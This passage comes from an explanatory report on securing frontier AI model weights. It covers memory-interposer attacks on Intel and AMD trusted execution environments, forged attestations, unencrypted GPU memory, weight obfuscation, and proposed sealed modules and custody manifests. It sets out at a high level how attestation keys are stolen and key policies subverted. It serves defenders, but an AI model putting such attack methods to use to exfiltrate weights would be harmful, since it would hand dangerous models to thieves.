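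A group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University followed with WireTap, which reads memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack broke SGX's attestation, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes. Later in October, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers.

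| Attack | Servers affected | TEEs affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4, including third-generation Intel Xeons | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Access to protected memory, with the ability to corrupt or replay it |
| WireTap | DDR4, third-generation Intel Xeons | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, including recent Intel Xeons and AMD's Zen 5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

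Chuang and colleagues needed control of the server's operating system as well as physical access. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), a notice about Battering RAM, likewise describes an attacker who has both high privileges and access to the motherboard. A TEE should withstand someone who controls the operating system, so breaking it required the interposer.

The attacks take advantage of the way server processors encrypt memory. If *M* is the processor's memory key, *a* the physical address and *x* the data, the processor stores

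$$C = \text{Encrypt}(M, a, x)$$

The same data at the same address always produces the same *C*. Someone watching the memory can therefore tell when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out what it is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. An older version of SGX, for personal computers, also mixed in a value *n* that changed on every write:

$$C = \text{Encrypt}(M, a, n, x)$$

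Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up this protection in its server chips to raise the amount of memory a TEE could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. The older limit was far too small for a frontier model, since 512 MB is about one four-thousandth of the 2 TB in the earlier example. Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in current processors through an update, so a full fix requires new hardware. The researchers expect interposer attacks to remain workable for the foreseeable future.

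The researchers also emphasize how little their equipment cost. Earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000, and they built theirs from second-hand parts. The lower cost matters a good deal for systems that any hobbyist can join with a server at home, but less for a frontier model, because $170,000 would hardly have deterred a government or rival company that wanted a model worth $200 million. Their main obstacle is getting physical access to a suitable server.

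### What a stolen attestation key can do

Intel gives each machine a certification key that authenticates the keys it uses to sign attestations. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from a machine that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", meaning it had all the current security fixes. With that key, they could sign false attestations on any computer, for software running without a TEE. A KMS that required genuine, fully patched Intel hardware would have accepted these attestations.

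To get the data key, a forger would put his own public key in the false attestation, and the KMS would encrypt its reply to that key. The researchers tested blockchain services and AI tools that rely on the same attestations, but did not try this forgery against a cloud KMS guarding a model.

In one test involving NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, the researchers attacked dstack, a kit for running software in Intel's TEEs, and found that they could pass off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They then ran a programming notebook and a chatbot interface without any TEE protection, and both passed the NVIDIA check.

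They did not extract a key from the GPU, and its signature was genuine. But *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that these GPUs need a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV to provide confidential computing. If the processor's attestation is false, a genuine GPU attestation shows only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere. Combining evidence from two companies therefore provides less protection than it seems to, unless the verifying service can tell that both chips are in the same machine.

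An interposer can also expose secrets inside a TEE, so better attestation would not solve the whole problem. Chuang and colleagues took a private key directly from a TEE in the blockchain network Secret and used it to obtain a master key shared by the computers that process the network's transactions. An AI developer whose servers pass one data key from TEE to TEE would face the same risk. Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest processors, despite Ciphertext Hiding, a feature AMD had added to keep a malicious hypervisor from studying the encrypted data.

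### What the chip makers say they protect against

Intel and AMD both replied that their TEEs were never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope, and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as the DDR5 platforms concerned. Intel has suggested a memory-integrity mode on its newer Xeons as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode helps detect tampering, but it would not obviously help against the TEE.fail attack, which only has to read the encrypted data.

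AMD said it would release no mitigations for Battering RAM, and took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It does sometimes address attacks outside its stated threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates from December 2025 for a different attack that also required physical access. An update could address that flaw, whereas the memory encryption is part of the processor's design.

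NVIDIA's position is less clear-cut. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe link encryption that helps guard against physical attacks on the connection between processor and GPU. They also treat restricted entry and vetted technicians as part of securing a system, which leaves some of the work to the data centre's operator. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI*, addressed partly to companies that own models, says more broadly that even infrastructure administrators "with full system privileges" cannot access a model inside a TEE. That claim is reasonable for administrators who have only software privileges, but after TEE.fail, NVIDIA's customers shouldn't extend it to those who can also open the server.

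The chip makers' limits suit a bank that trusts its cloud provider's physical security and wants protection from hacked administrator accounts. They are a poor match for RAND's SL4, which requires the TEE itself to resist physical attacks. RAND had already noted that GPU TEEs fell short, and the 2025 attacks show that the processor TEEs those GPUs depend on also fall short. Neither Intel nor AMD plans to make the affected chips meet the requirement.

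The attacks also undermine Pattern Labs and Anthropic's assumption that nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key. Someone who owns the host machine can now steal that key for under $1,000, at least on the Intel processors that Chuang and colleagues tested.

### Who can get at a server

An intruder who takes over a developer's cloud account from another country can't open a server in the provider's data centre. *TEE Anchor* notes more generally that machines in tightly guarded places are more resistant to these physical attacks.

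If the KMS accepts an attestation from any genuine Intel processor, the intruder might be able to use an attestation key extracted from a server he has bought himself, without touching the server that runs the model. He would still need credentials that the KMS accepts and a copy of the encrypted weights, but a control-plane intruder may already have both. This is an inference from TEE.fail's finding that a stolen key works on any computer, and no one has publicly demonstrated such a theft from a frontier developer. The provider's guards and locked doors are therefore not sufficient if the KMS never checks which chip signed the attestation.

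The attack would not work directly against the attestations that AWS's Nitro system signs. None of the three attacks broke Nitro, and a key from an Intel or AMD processor could not produce Nitro's signature.

A dishonest insider has a simpler route to the motherboard, because technicians have ordinary reasons to open servers and replace memory. KU Leuven lists data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as ways an attacker could get this access, and says that the attack may leave no trace. A state could recruit a technician, intercept equipment on its way to the data centre, or use legal powers against a data centre in its own territory. RAND's SL4 covers state attackers of this kind, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard doesn't.

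Physical access is even easier if customers run the model in their own buildings. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says its protection extends to proprietary models deployed on customers' premises, and NVIDIA has a reference design, last updated in June 2026, for running such models on self-hosted virtual machines. The customer who might want to copy the weights then also owns the server and has unlimited time to attack it. A developer with a dangerous model has much more reason to worry about this arrangement than about a well-run cloud data centre.

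#### An attack without physical access

Some attacks on confidential computing don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) reports that researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The chip derives its attestation-signing key from this secret. As the title implies, someone who has the secret may be able to make an insecure machine appear fully updated.

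Milan belongs to AMD's older EPYC 7003 series, so the result doesn't show that AMD's current processors have the same flaw. But if an intruder can launch the attack after taking over a host's software, it is more worrying for a cloud customer than Battering RAM. Heckler also needed only software, but it did not yield a key for signing false attestations.

Another extraction reported in 2026 is much less relevant to the security of maintained cloud servers. In March, a researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies said he had extracted a "Global Wrapping Key" from Intel's Gemini Lake, a low-power platform for small computers. This key is internal to the chip and unrelated to a wrapping key in a KMS. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had worked on systems in his possession that lacked the latest fixes and a recommended setting.

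### Proving where a chip is

Ordinary attestation can show what software is running on a genuine chip, but not whether the chip is in a guarded data centre. After TEE.fail, some services began checking location too. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre. *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organisation endorse TEEs, so that customers can rely on more than the chip maker's signature.

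Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter option, in which the customer lists individual processors known to be in secure places. A KMS that used such a list would release the data key only if

$$\text{signature is valid, and } m \in A, \text{ and } c \in L$$

where *m* is the software's measurement, *A* the set of approved measurements, *c* the identity of the chip and *L* the list of approved chips. An attestation key from a server bought on the second-hand market would fail the last test. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain services are already implementing location checks and lists of approved processors.

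This looks like the most useful immediate response for an AI developer because it doesn't require new processors. It would stop an intruder who can obtain a chip of the right type but can't get into the data centre, though not a technician who extracts the key from a chip already on the list, since that chip would pass all three tests.

Someone must also maintain the list. If the cloud provider does so through its control plane, an intruder there might add his own chip, as he might edit a key policy. The developer would also be trusting the provider to report where its machines are, although confidential computing was meant partly to reduce that trust. A developer could instead keep the list in a key manager outside that cloud and require several people to approve changes, but would still need the provider's help to learn which chips are in which rooms.

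The list of approved chips is reliable only if each chip was secure before it was approved. Someone could copy a chip's key before delivery and use it once the developer had approved the chip, and checking the chip's location later would not reveal the copying. The Cloud Security Alliance's advice to track HSMs from manufacture to disposal therefore applies to these processors too.

Data-centre controls must cover the remaining risk. A developer could require two technicians to be present whenever anyone opens a server that handles weights, and remove that server's processor from the list if anyone opens it without approval. RAND's requirement of a separate room would help, because technicians working on other customers' machines would have no reason to enter it. These rules are expensive for a large fleet, where memory fails routinely, but they restrict the people best placed to use an interposer.

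### Weights in GPU memory

The three attacks target the processor's main memory. While a model runs, its weights sit mostly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is in the same package as the GPU. The HBM and GPU have no socket between them where an attacker could insert an interposer like those in the 2025 attacks, so reading HBM directly should be considerably harder.

But HBM may not be encrypted. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control who can read HBM but leave the weights there in plaintext, even with confidential computing switched on. They explain that encrypting the memory would slow every read, and the GPU reads the weights every time it runs the model. They conclude that someone who probed the hardware or bypassed the firmware could still recover the weights.

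Jain and colleagues support this claim with a citation. They ran their own tests on NVIDIA's L40S, which belongs to neither generation. NVIDIA's documentation is consistent with the claim. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a GPU that decrypts incoming data while moving it into "internal protected storage", which sounds like access control over plaintext.

| GPU generation | Links between GPUs | Weights in GPU memory |
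|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Unprotected, according to Nutanix | Plaintext behind access controls, according to Jain and colleagues |
| Blackwell | Encrypted within a protected group, according to Jain and colleagues | Plaintext behind access controls, according to Jain and colleagues |
| Rubin | Protected across a full rack, according to Jain and colleagues | Unclear |

The sources differ on whether Hopper's GPU-to-GPU links are encrypted. Jain and colleagues describe GPU-to-GPU connections as encrypted without distinguishing Hopper from Blackwell. Nutanix's more specific statement is probably more reliable, because NVIDIA's white paper treats the two generations' multi-GPU modes separately.

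NVIDIA's public statements don't make clear whether memory is encrypted on Rubin, the newest of the three generations. NVIDIA says its confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution", but it uses the same phrase for Hopper and Blackwell. Rubin's clearest improvement is a larger protected area, which can cover a whole rack in the Vera Rubin NVL72 system. This helps when a model is spread over many GPUs. Jain and colleagues note that traffic between racks is still outside the protected area, and that one unprotected machine in the cluster breaks the guarantee for the whole system.

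Outsiders have difficulty checking such details. Because only one component, the GPU's kernel module, is open source, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the system together from scattered documents and experiments, and used reasoned guesses for parts that could not be tested. A developer that depends on these GPUs should ask NVIDIA directly about memory encryption and request an answer that specifies the GPU generation.

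#### Hiding the layout of the weights

CloakLM is a program that tries to make copied GPU memory useless. Software for running models normally stores weights in large, orderly blocks, which makes them easier for a thief to reassemble. CloakLM shuffles the layers and scatters the weights across physical memory in 2 MB pages. It also adds meaningless traffic to the connection between processor and GPU, which slows anyone copying data through it.

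Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against an attacker who had the model's architecture and one correct input-output pair. They reconstructed up to 11 GB of weights from copied memory in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time with it. The shuffling took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and they measured no noticeable slowdown while the model ran.

The size of the puzzle explains much of this result. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which someone could arrange in

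$$32! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{35}$$

orders. Trying them all is hopeless. A clever thief might not have to, because the numbers in neighbouring pages could resemble each other, or he could solve one layer at a time. The tests are good evidence against the reconstruction method that Jain and colleagues used, but they don't establish that a state laboratory with a copy of the memory and several months would fail. The researchers themselves describe the goal as raising the thief's costs, not guaranteeing secrecy.

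Jain and colleagues recommend using CloakLM alongside confidential computing. They say that most models run without confidential computing, and they put the slowdown it causes at roughly 10–20%. Nutanix's figure for large models running steadily is lower, so speed alone seems a weak reason to run a dangerous model without confidential computing.

CloakLM also assumes that the server's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy, because anyone who can read the page mappings can undo the shuffling. It might hinder a technician who copies a GPU's memory, but it would do little against an intruder who has taken over the host through the cloud's control plane, unless a TEE prevents the intruder from reading the mappings.

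## Two proposals that go beyond guarding the key

An ordinary HSM can use a wrapping key on a server's behalf without revealing it, but it can't do the same with a model's weights. As Anthropic explains in its work on confidential inference, a model's calculations need direct access to the weight values.

The secure weight module is a proposal to run the whole calculation inside a device as closed as an HSM. The Weight Custody Manifest, which the confidential computing company OPAQUE published in September 2026, works with today's chips and sets stricter conditions for giving them the data key.

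### A sealed device that runs the model

The idea of a secure weight module dates back to at least 2024, when RAND included such a device in its recommendations for SL5. *AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 research agenda, describes one in more detail.

The module would store the weights and do all the computation behind a tamper-resistant boundary. Its accelerator would have a small set of instructions, none of which could copy the weights out. The weights would sit in their own write-once memory. Fixed circuits would connect that memory to a separate area for the user's input and the model's answer. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything else.

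| | HSM | TEE | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Keys | Whatever its program loads, such as a data key and weights | The weights, both stored and in use |
| What runs inside | A fixed set of cryptographic operations | General software, often with an operating system | Only the operations needed to run the model, and perhaps a few others |
| What comes out | Signatures, decrypted data keys | Anything the program sends | The model's answers |
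| Availability | On sale | For rent in the cloud | Proposed |

According to *AI Security Priorities*, even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, and compromising any one of them can expose the weights. The proposed module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers. The Heckler attack broke into confidential machines by disturbing ordinary Linux programs, which the module would not run.

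A chip this specialised might also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design does only what its specification permits. But it would still need roughly the computing power of a GPU, so it would be far more complicated than the cryptographic hardware in an HSM.

### Eighth place on the 2026 agenda

Researchers from RAND and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) began the agenda with five interviews, which helped them list 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. After the researchers merged some overlapping entries in the final list of 68, the secure weight module ranked eighth.

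The researchers converted the ratings before averaging them. A 5 counted as 100, a 4 as 10, a 3 as 1, a 2 as 0 and a 1 as −10, so the average depends mostly on how many people gave a 5. The module averaged 35.54, close to what it would get from four 5s and ten 4s:

$$\frac{4 \times 100 + 10 \times 10}{14} \approx 35.7$$

If all 14 rated the module, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would have added about 6.4 points (90/14) and lifted it to fifth place, while one changing a 5 to a 4 would have dropped it out of the top ten. The ranking is decent evidence that several well-informed people consider the device very important, but its exact place is not very informative.

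The participants ranked confidential computing fourth and agreed more closely about it. Both projects scored low on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated by dividing importance by the estimated effort and by the number of existing efforts plus one. The module scored 0.03 and confidential computing 0.02, compared with 2.29 for an online hub of security documents. The low scores could reflect the projects' difficulty, the amount of existing work, or both.

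Sella Nevo is the lead author of RAND's 2024 study and a senior author of the agenda, so the two publications are not independent endorsements of the device. The ratings did come from the workshop's participants, but the researchers recruited them largely through professional networks.

### Building one for a frontier model

To unlock the 2 TB model of the earlier examples, an HSM handles 32 bytes. A secure weight module would have to read the weights over and over. VentureBeat gives figures for AMD's Helios, a rack of AI accelerators: 31 TB of memory, with a total bandwidth of 1.4 petabytes per second. If the model used every weight at each step, a machine with that bandwidth would need at least

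$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}}{1.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 0.0014 \text{ seconds}$$

to read them once. It would do this for every new token, although one reading can serve many users at the same time. At such speeds, a module would probably have to leave its memory unencrypted, as NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly do, and rely on its casing.

The casing would be much harder to design than an HSM's. At 216 GB per chip, the model needs at least ten accelerators, which together give off several kilowatts of heat. Pipes or vents have to pass through the casing to carry the heat away, and someone could try to insert a probe through any of these openings.

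The developer could instead seal each accelerator separately. Someone who broke into one of the ten would then get about a tenth of the weights. But the accelerators exchange data constantly, so they would have to encrypt their connections and verify one another. A service running 500 copies of the model would have 5,000 sealed accelerators, and the developer would have to load, update and eventually replace every one.

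Repairs are awkward too, because a technician can't replace failed memory in a device that erases itself when opened. This is partly an advantage, because a dishonest technician can't use a repair as an excuse to open the server. The developer still has to diagnose faults without opening the device, and *AI Security Priorities* suggests using signed error reports that reveal nothing about the weights.

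A firmware update changes the device's measurement, so the developer would have to coordinate each security fix with every system that checks attestations. *AI Security Priorities* proposes that the hardware itself prevent anyone from reading out the weights, so that no software compromise could lift the restriction. That is the right choice against an intruder who can sign firmware, but the developer couldn't patch a mistake in that part of the hardware.

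A chip with so few instructions might also be unable to run a model with a new architecture. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the company Taalas makes chips with one model's weights built permanently into the silicon. These chips produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times a GPU's speed, but a customer would need new chips to change the model. Putting weights into silicon makes them harder to copy, but that alone wouldn't stop a well-equipped laboratory from examining the circuits. A secure weight module would need to resist this.

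*AI Security Priorities* reports that leading firms estimate tamper resistance against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop. The agenda puts the complete module several years from production. In July it still called the device "proposed" and listed its main parts as work for someone to take on, so there was probably no working prototype.

### What a cloud administrator could still do

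An intruder who controlled the cloud's administrative systems could switch a module off and perhaps send it questions, but no administrative command would make it return the weights. That would be a large improvement over a server whose memory the intruder might find a way to read.

But the developer still has to load the weights into the module. If they come from an encrypted file whose wrapping key is kept in an ordinary KMS, the intruder can rewrite the key policy and decrypt the file without attacking the module. To prevent this, the developer would have to encrypt every stored copy so that only genuine modules could decrypt it. Whoever decides which modules are genuine would then hold the power that a key administrator has today.

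*AI Security Priorities* leaves open who should create, hold and replace the module's keys. In systems based on TEEs, the hardware vendor does this by default, but the agenda suggests that secure weight modules may need a different arrangement. A single vendor would be a poor choice for a device meant to stop intelligence agencies, because an agency could concentrate its efforts on that vendor.

The intruder could also try to learn the weights from the model's answers. RAND reported in 2024 that researchers had recovered the embedding matrices, one part of the weights, from several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. Some of the experts RAND interviewed called extracting weights this way very easy, while others called it obviously infeasible. In distillation, a thief trains a new model to imitate the answers, without needing the original weights.

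*AI Security Priorities* suggests returning only the most likely tokens, withholding the model's reasoning, adding noise to its output and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Some of these measures would make the model less useful to customers. No casing can fix the leakage, which the agenda describes as an unsolved problem for many uses of AI.

### A sealed building

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes applying similar restrictions to a whole facility. Designers would divide its systems into strictly separated parts, use data diodes (one-way data links), and formally verify the protocols between the parts. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024, but by August 2026 it was proposing an SL5 facility that it said could be built with proven technologies.

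RAND also recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, so the claim is that the technology is available, not that a design is ready to build. A building has practical advantages over a sealed box, since it has room for ordinary cooling and lets supervised staff replace broken parts.

The facility would be less flexible, with limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. If the operator kept its administration separate from any public cloud, an intruder in that cloud's control plane would have no direct way to change the facility's rules. The remaining risk would come from the people who run the building and approve what enters it. The facility looks like the more realistic option for a dangerous model with few users, but it would be very restrictive for a popular chatbot.

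### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE designed its manifest for models that leave their developer's servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that customers are asking AI companies to run valuable models on infrastructure the customers control, including clouds that keep data within a country's borders. Once the weights are there, the developer has a contract but no technical way to enforce it. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says the manifest "protects the model from the customer."

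Siddique describes the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The foundation is not an independent reviewer, because OPAQUE (2026) announced in July that it had joined. The manifest contains:

- the identity of the model's weights;
- the measurements of the software that may run them;
- the evidence that the processor and, if required, the GPU must supply;
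- signatures from the model's builder and its custodian, the party that operates the key-release service.

It can also link to OpenSSF Model Signing, a separate scheme that helps customers check who published a model.

The key-release service, or broker, uses attested key release, much as Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. The broker also sends each server a single-use challenge, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. If *F* is the manifest, *h* the manifest identity stored in the broker, *m* the server's measurement and *A* the set of approved measurements, the main conditions are

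$$\text{Hash}(F) = h, \text{ both signatures are valid, } m \in A, \text{ and the evidence is genuine and fresh}$$

The broker also checks whether anyone has revoked the relevant approvals. The stored value *h* guards against a thief who writes his own manifest, approves his own software and signs the result with his own keys. His signatures would be valid, but the hash would not match *h*.

The server's permission expires unless the server renews it. If the server misses a renewal, it has to stop answering requests and erase its key, which gives a developer some control after a contract ends or a flaw is discovered. But this works only if the server's software follows the rule, and the developer can't use it to recall weights that someone has already copied.

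#### A demonstration without the hardware

For his article, Siddique ran the public example twice with the same manifest. The broker released the key to a server reporting an approved measurement, and refused to release it after he changed the measurement. But the attestations were synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and the runs involved no model weights or TEE. Pogorelec notes that the broker and the server were parts of one ordinary program.

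The example shows that the code can compare a measurement with a list, which is useful for programmers but a very small part of the security problem. All 91 cases in OPAQUE's wider test suite passed, but those tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of a GPU's evidence.

OPAQUE says that it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Azure and Google Cloud, and that two separate builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. If true, these results show that the design works on real chips and that others can check that the program matches its source, but they don't show that the system resists an attack.

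Siddique acknowledges that an approved program with a function for exporting the weights would still have that function inside a TEE.

Forged attestations are a more serious problem here, because the manifest is meant partly for customers who own the server and could extract its signing key. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE acknowledges the published physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved them. The manifest therefore works better against careless administrators at an honest company than against a company determined to steal the model.

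Pogorelec's report on the launch names no model developer that has adopted the manifest. That isn't surprising for a specification still in developer preview, but it means the format has no public record of protecting a valuable model.

#### Who can change the manifest

The two signatures improve on an ordinary key policy because an administrator can't approve different software just by editing the list of measurements. The builder and the custodian would each have to sign the new version.

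This protection depends on the security of the broker that enforces it. Siddique has the custodian run the broker, and the custodian might be the customer or a cloud provider. An intruder who controlled the broker's configuration could replace *h* with the hash of his own manifest, or add his own certificate to those the broker trusts. The programmers of the public example configured it to accept synthetic evidence, and a real broker with altered settings might accept forged evidence too.

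If the broker gets the data key from a cloud KMS, he could instead edit that key's policy and leave the signed manifest intact.

The intruder gains much less if the broker and its keys are outside the compromised cloud, as with a KMS that the developer runs elsewhere. A developer that wants this protection should run the broker itself or choose a custodian whose administrators have no accounts in the cloud where the model runs.
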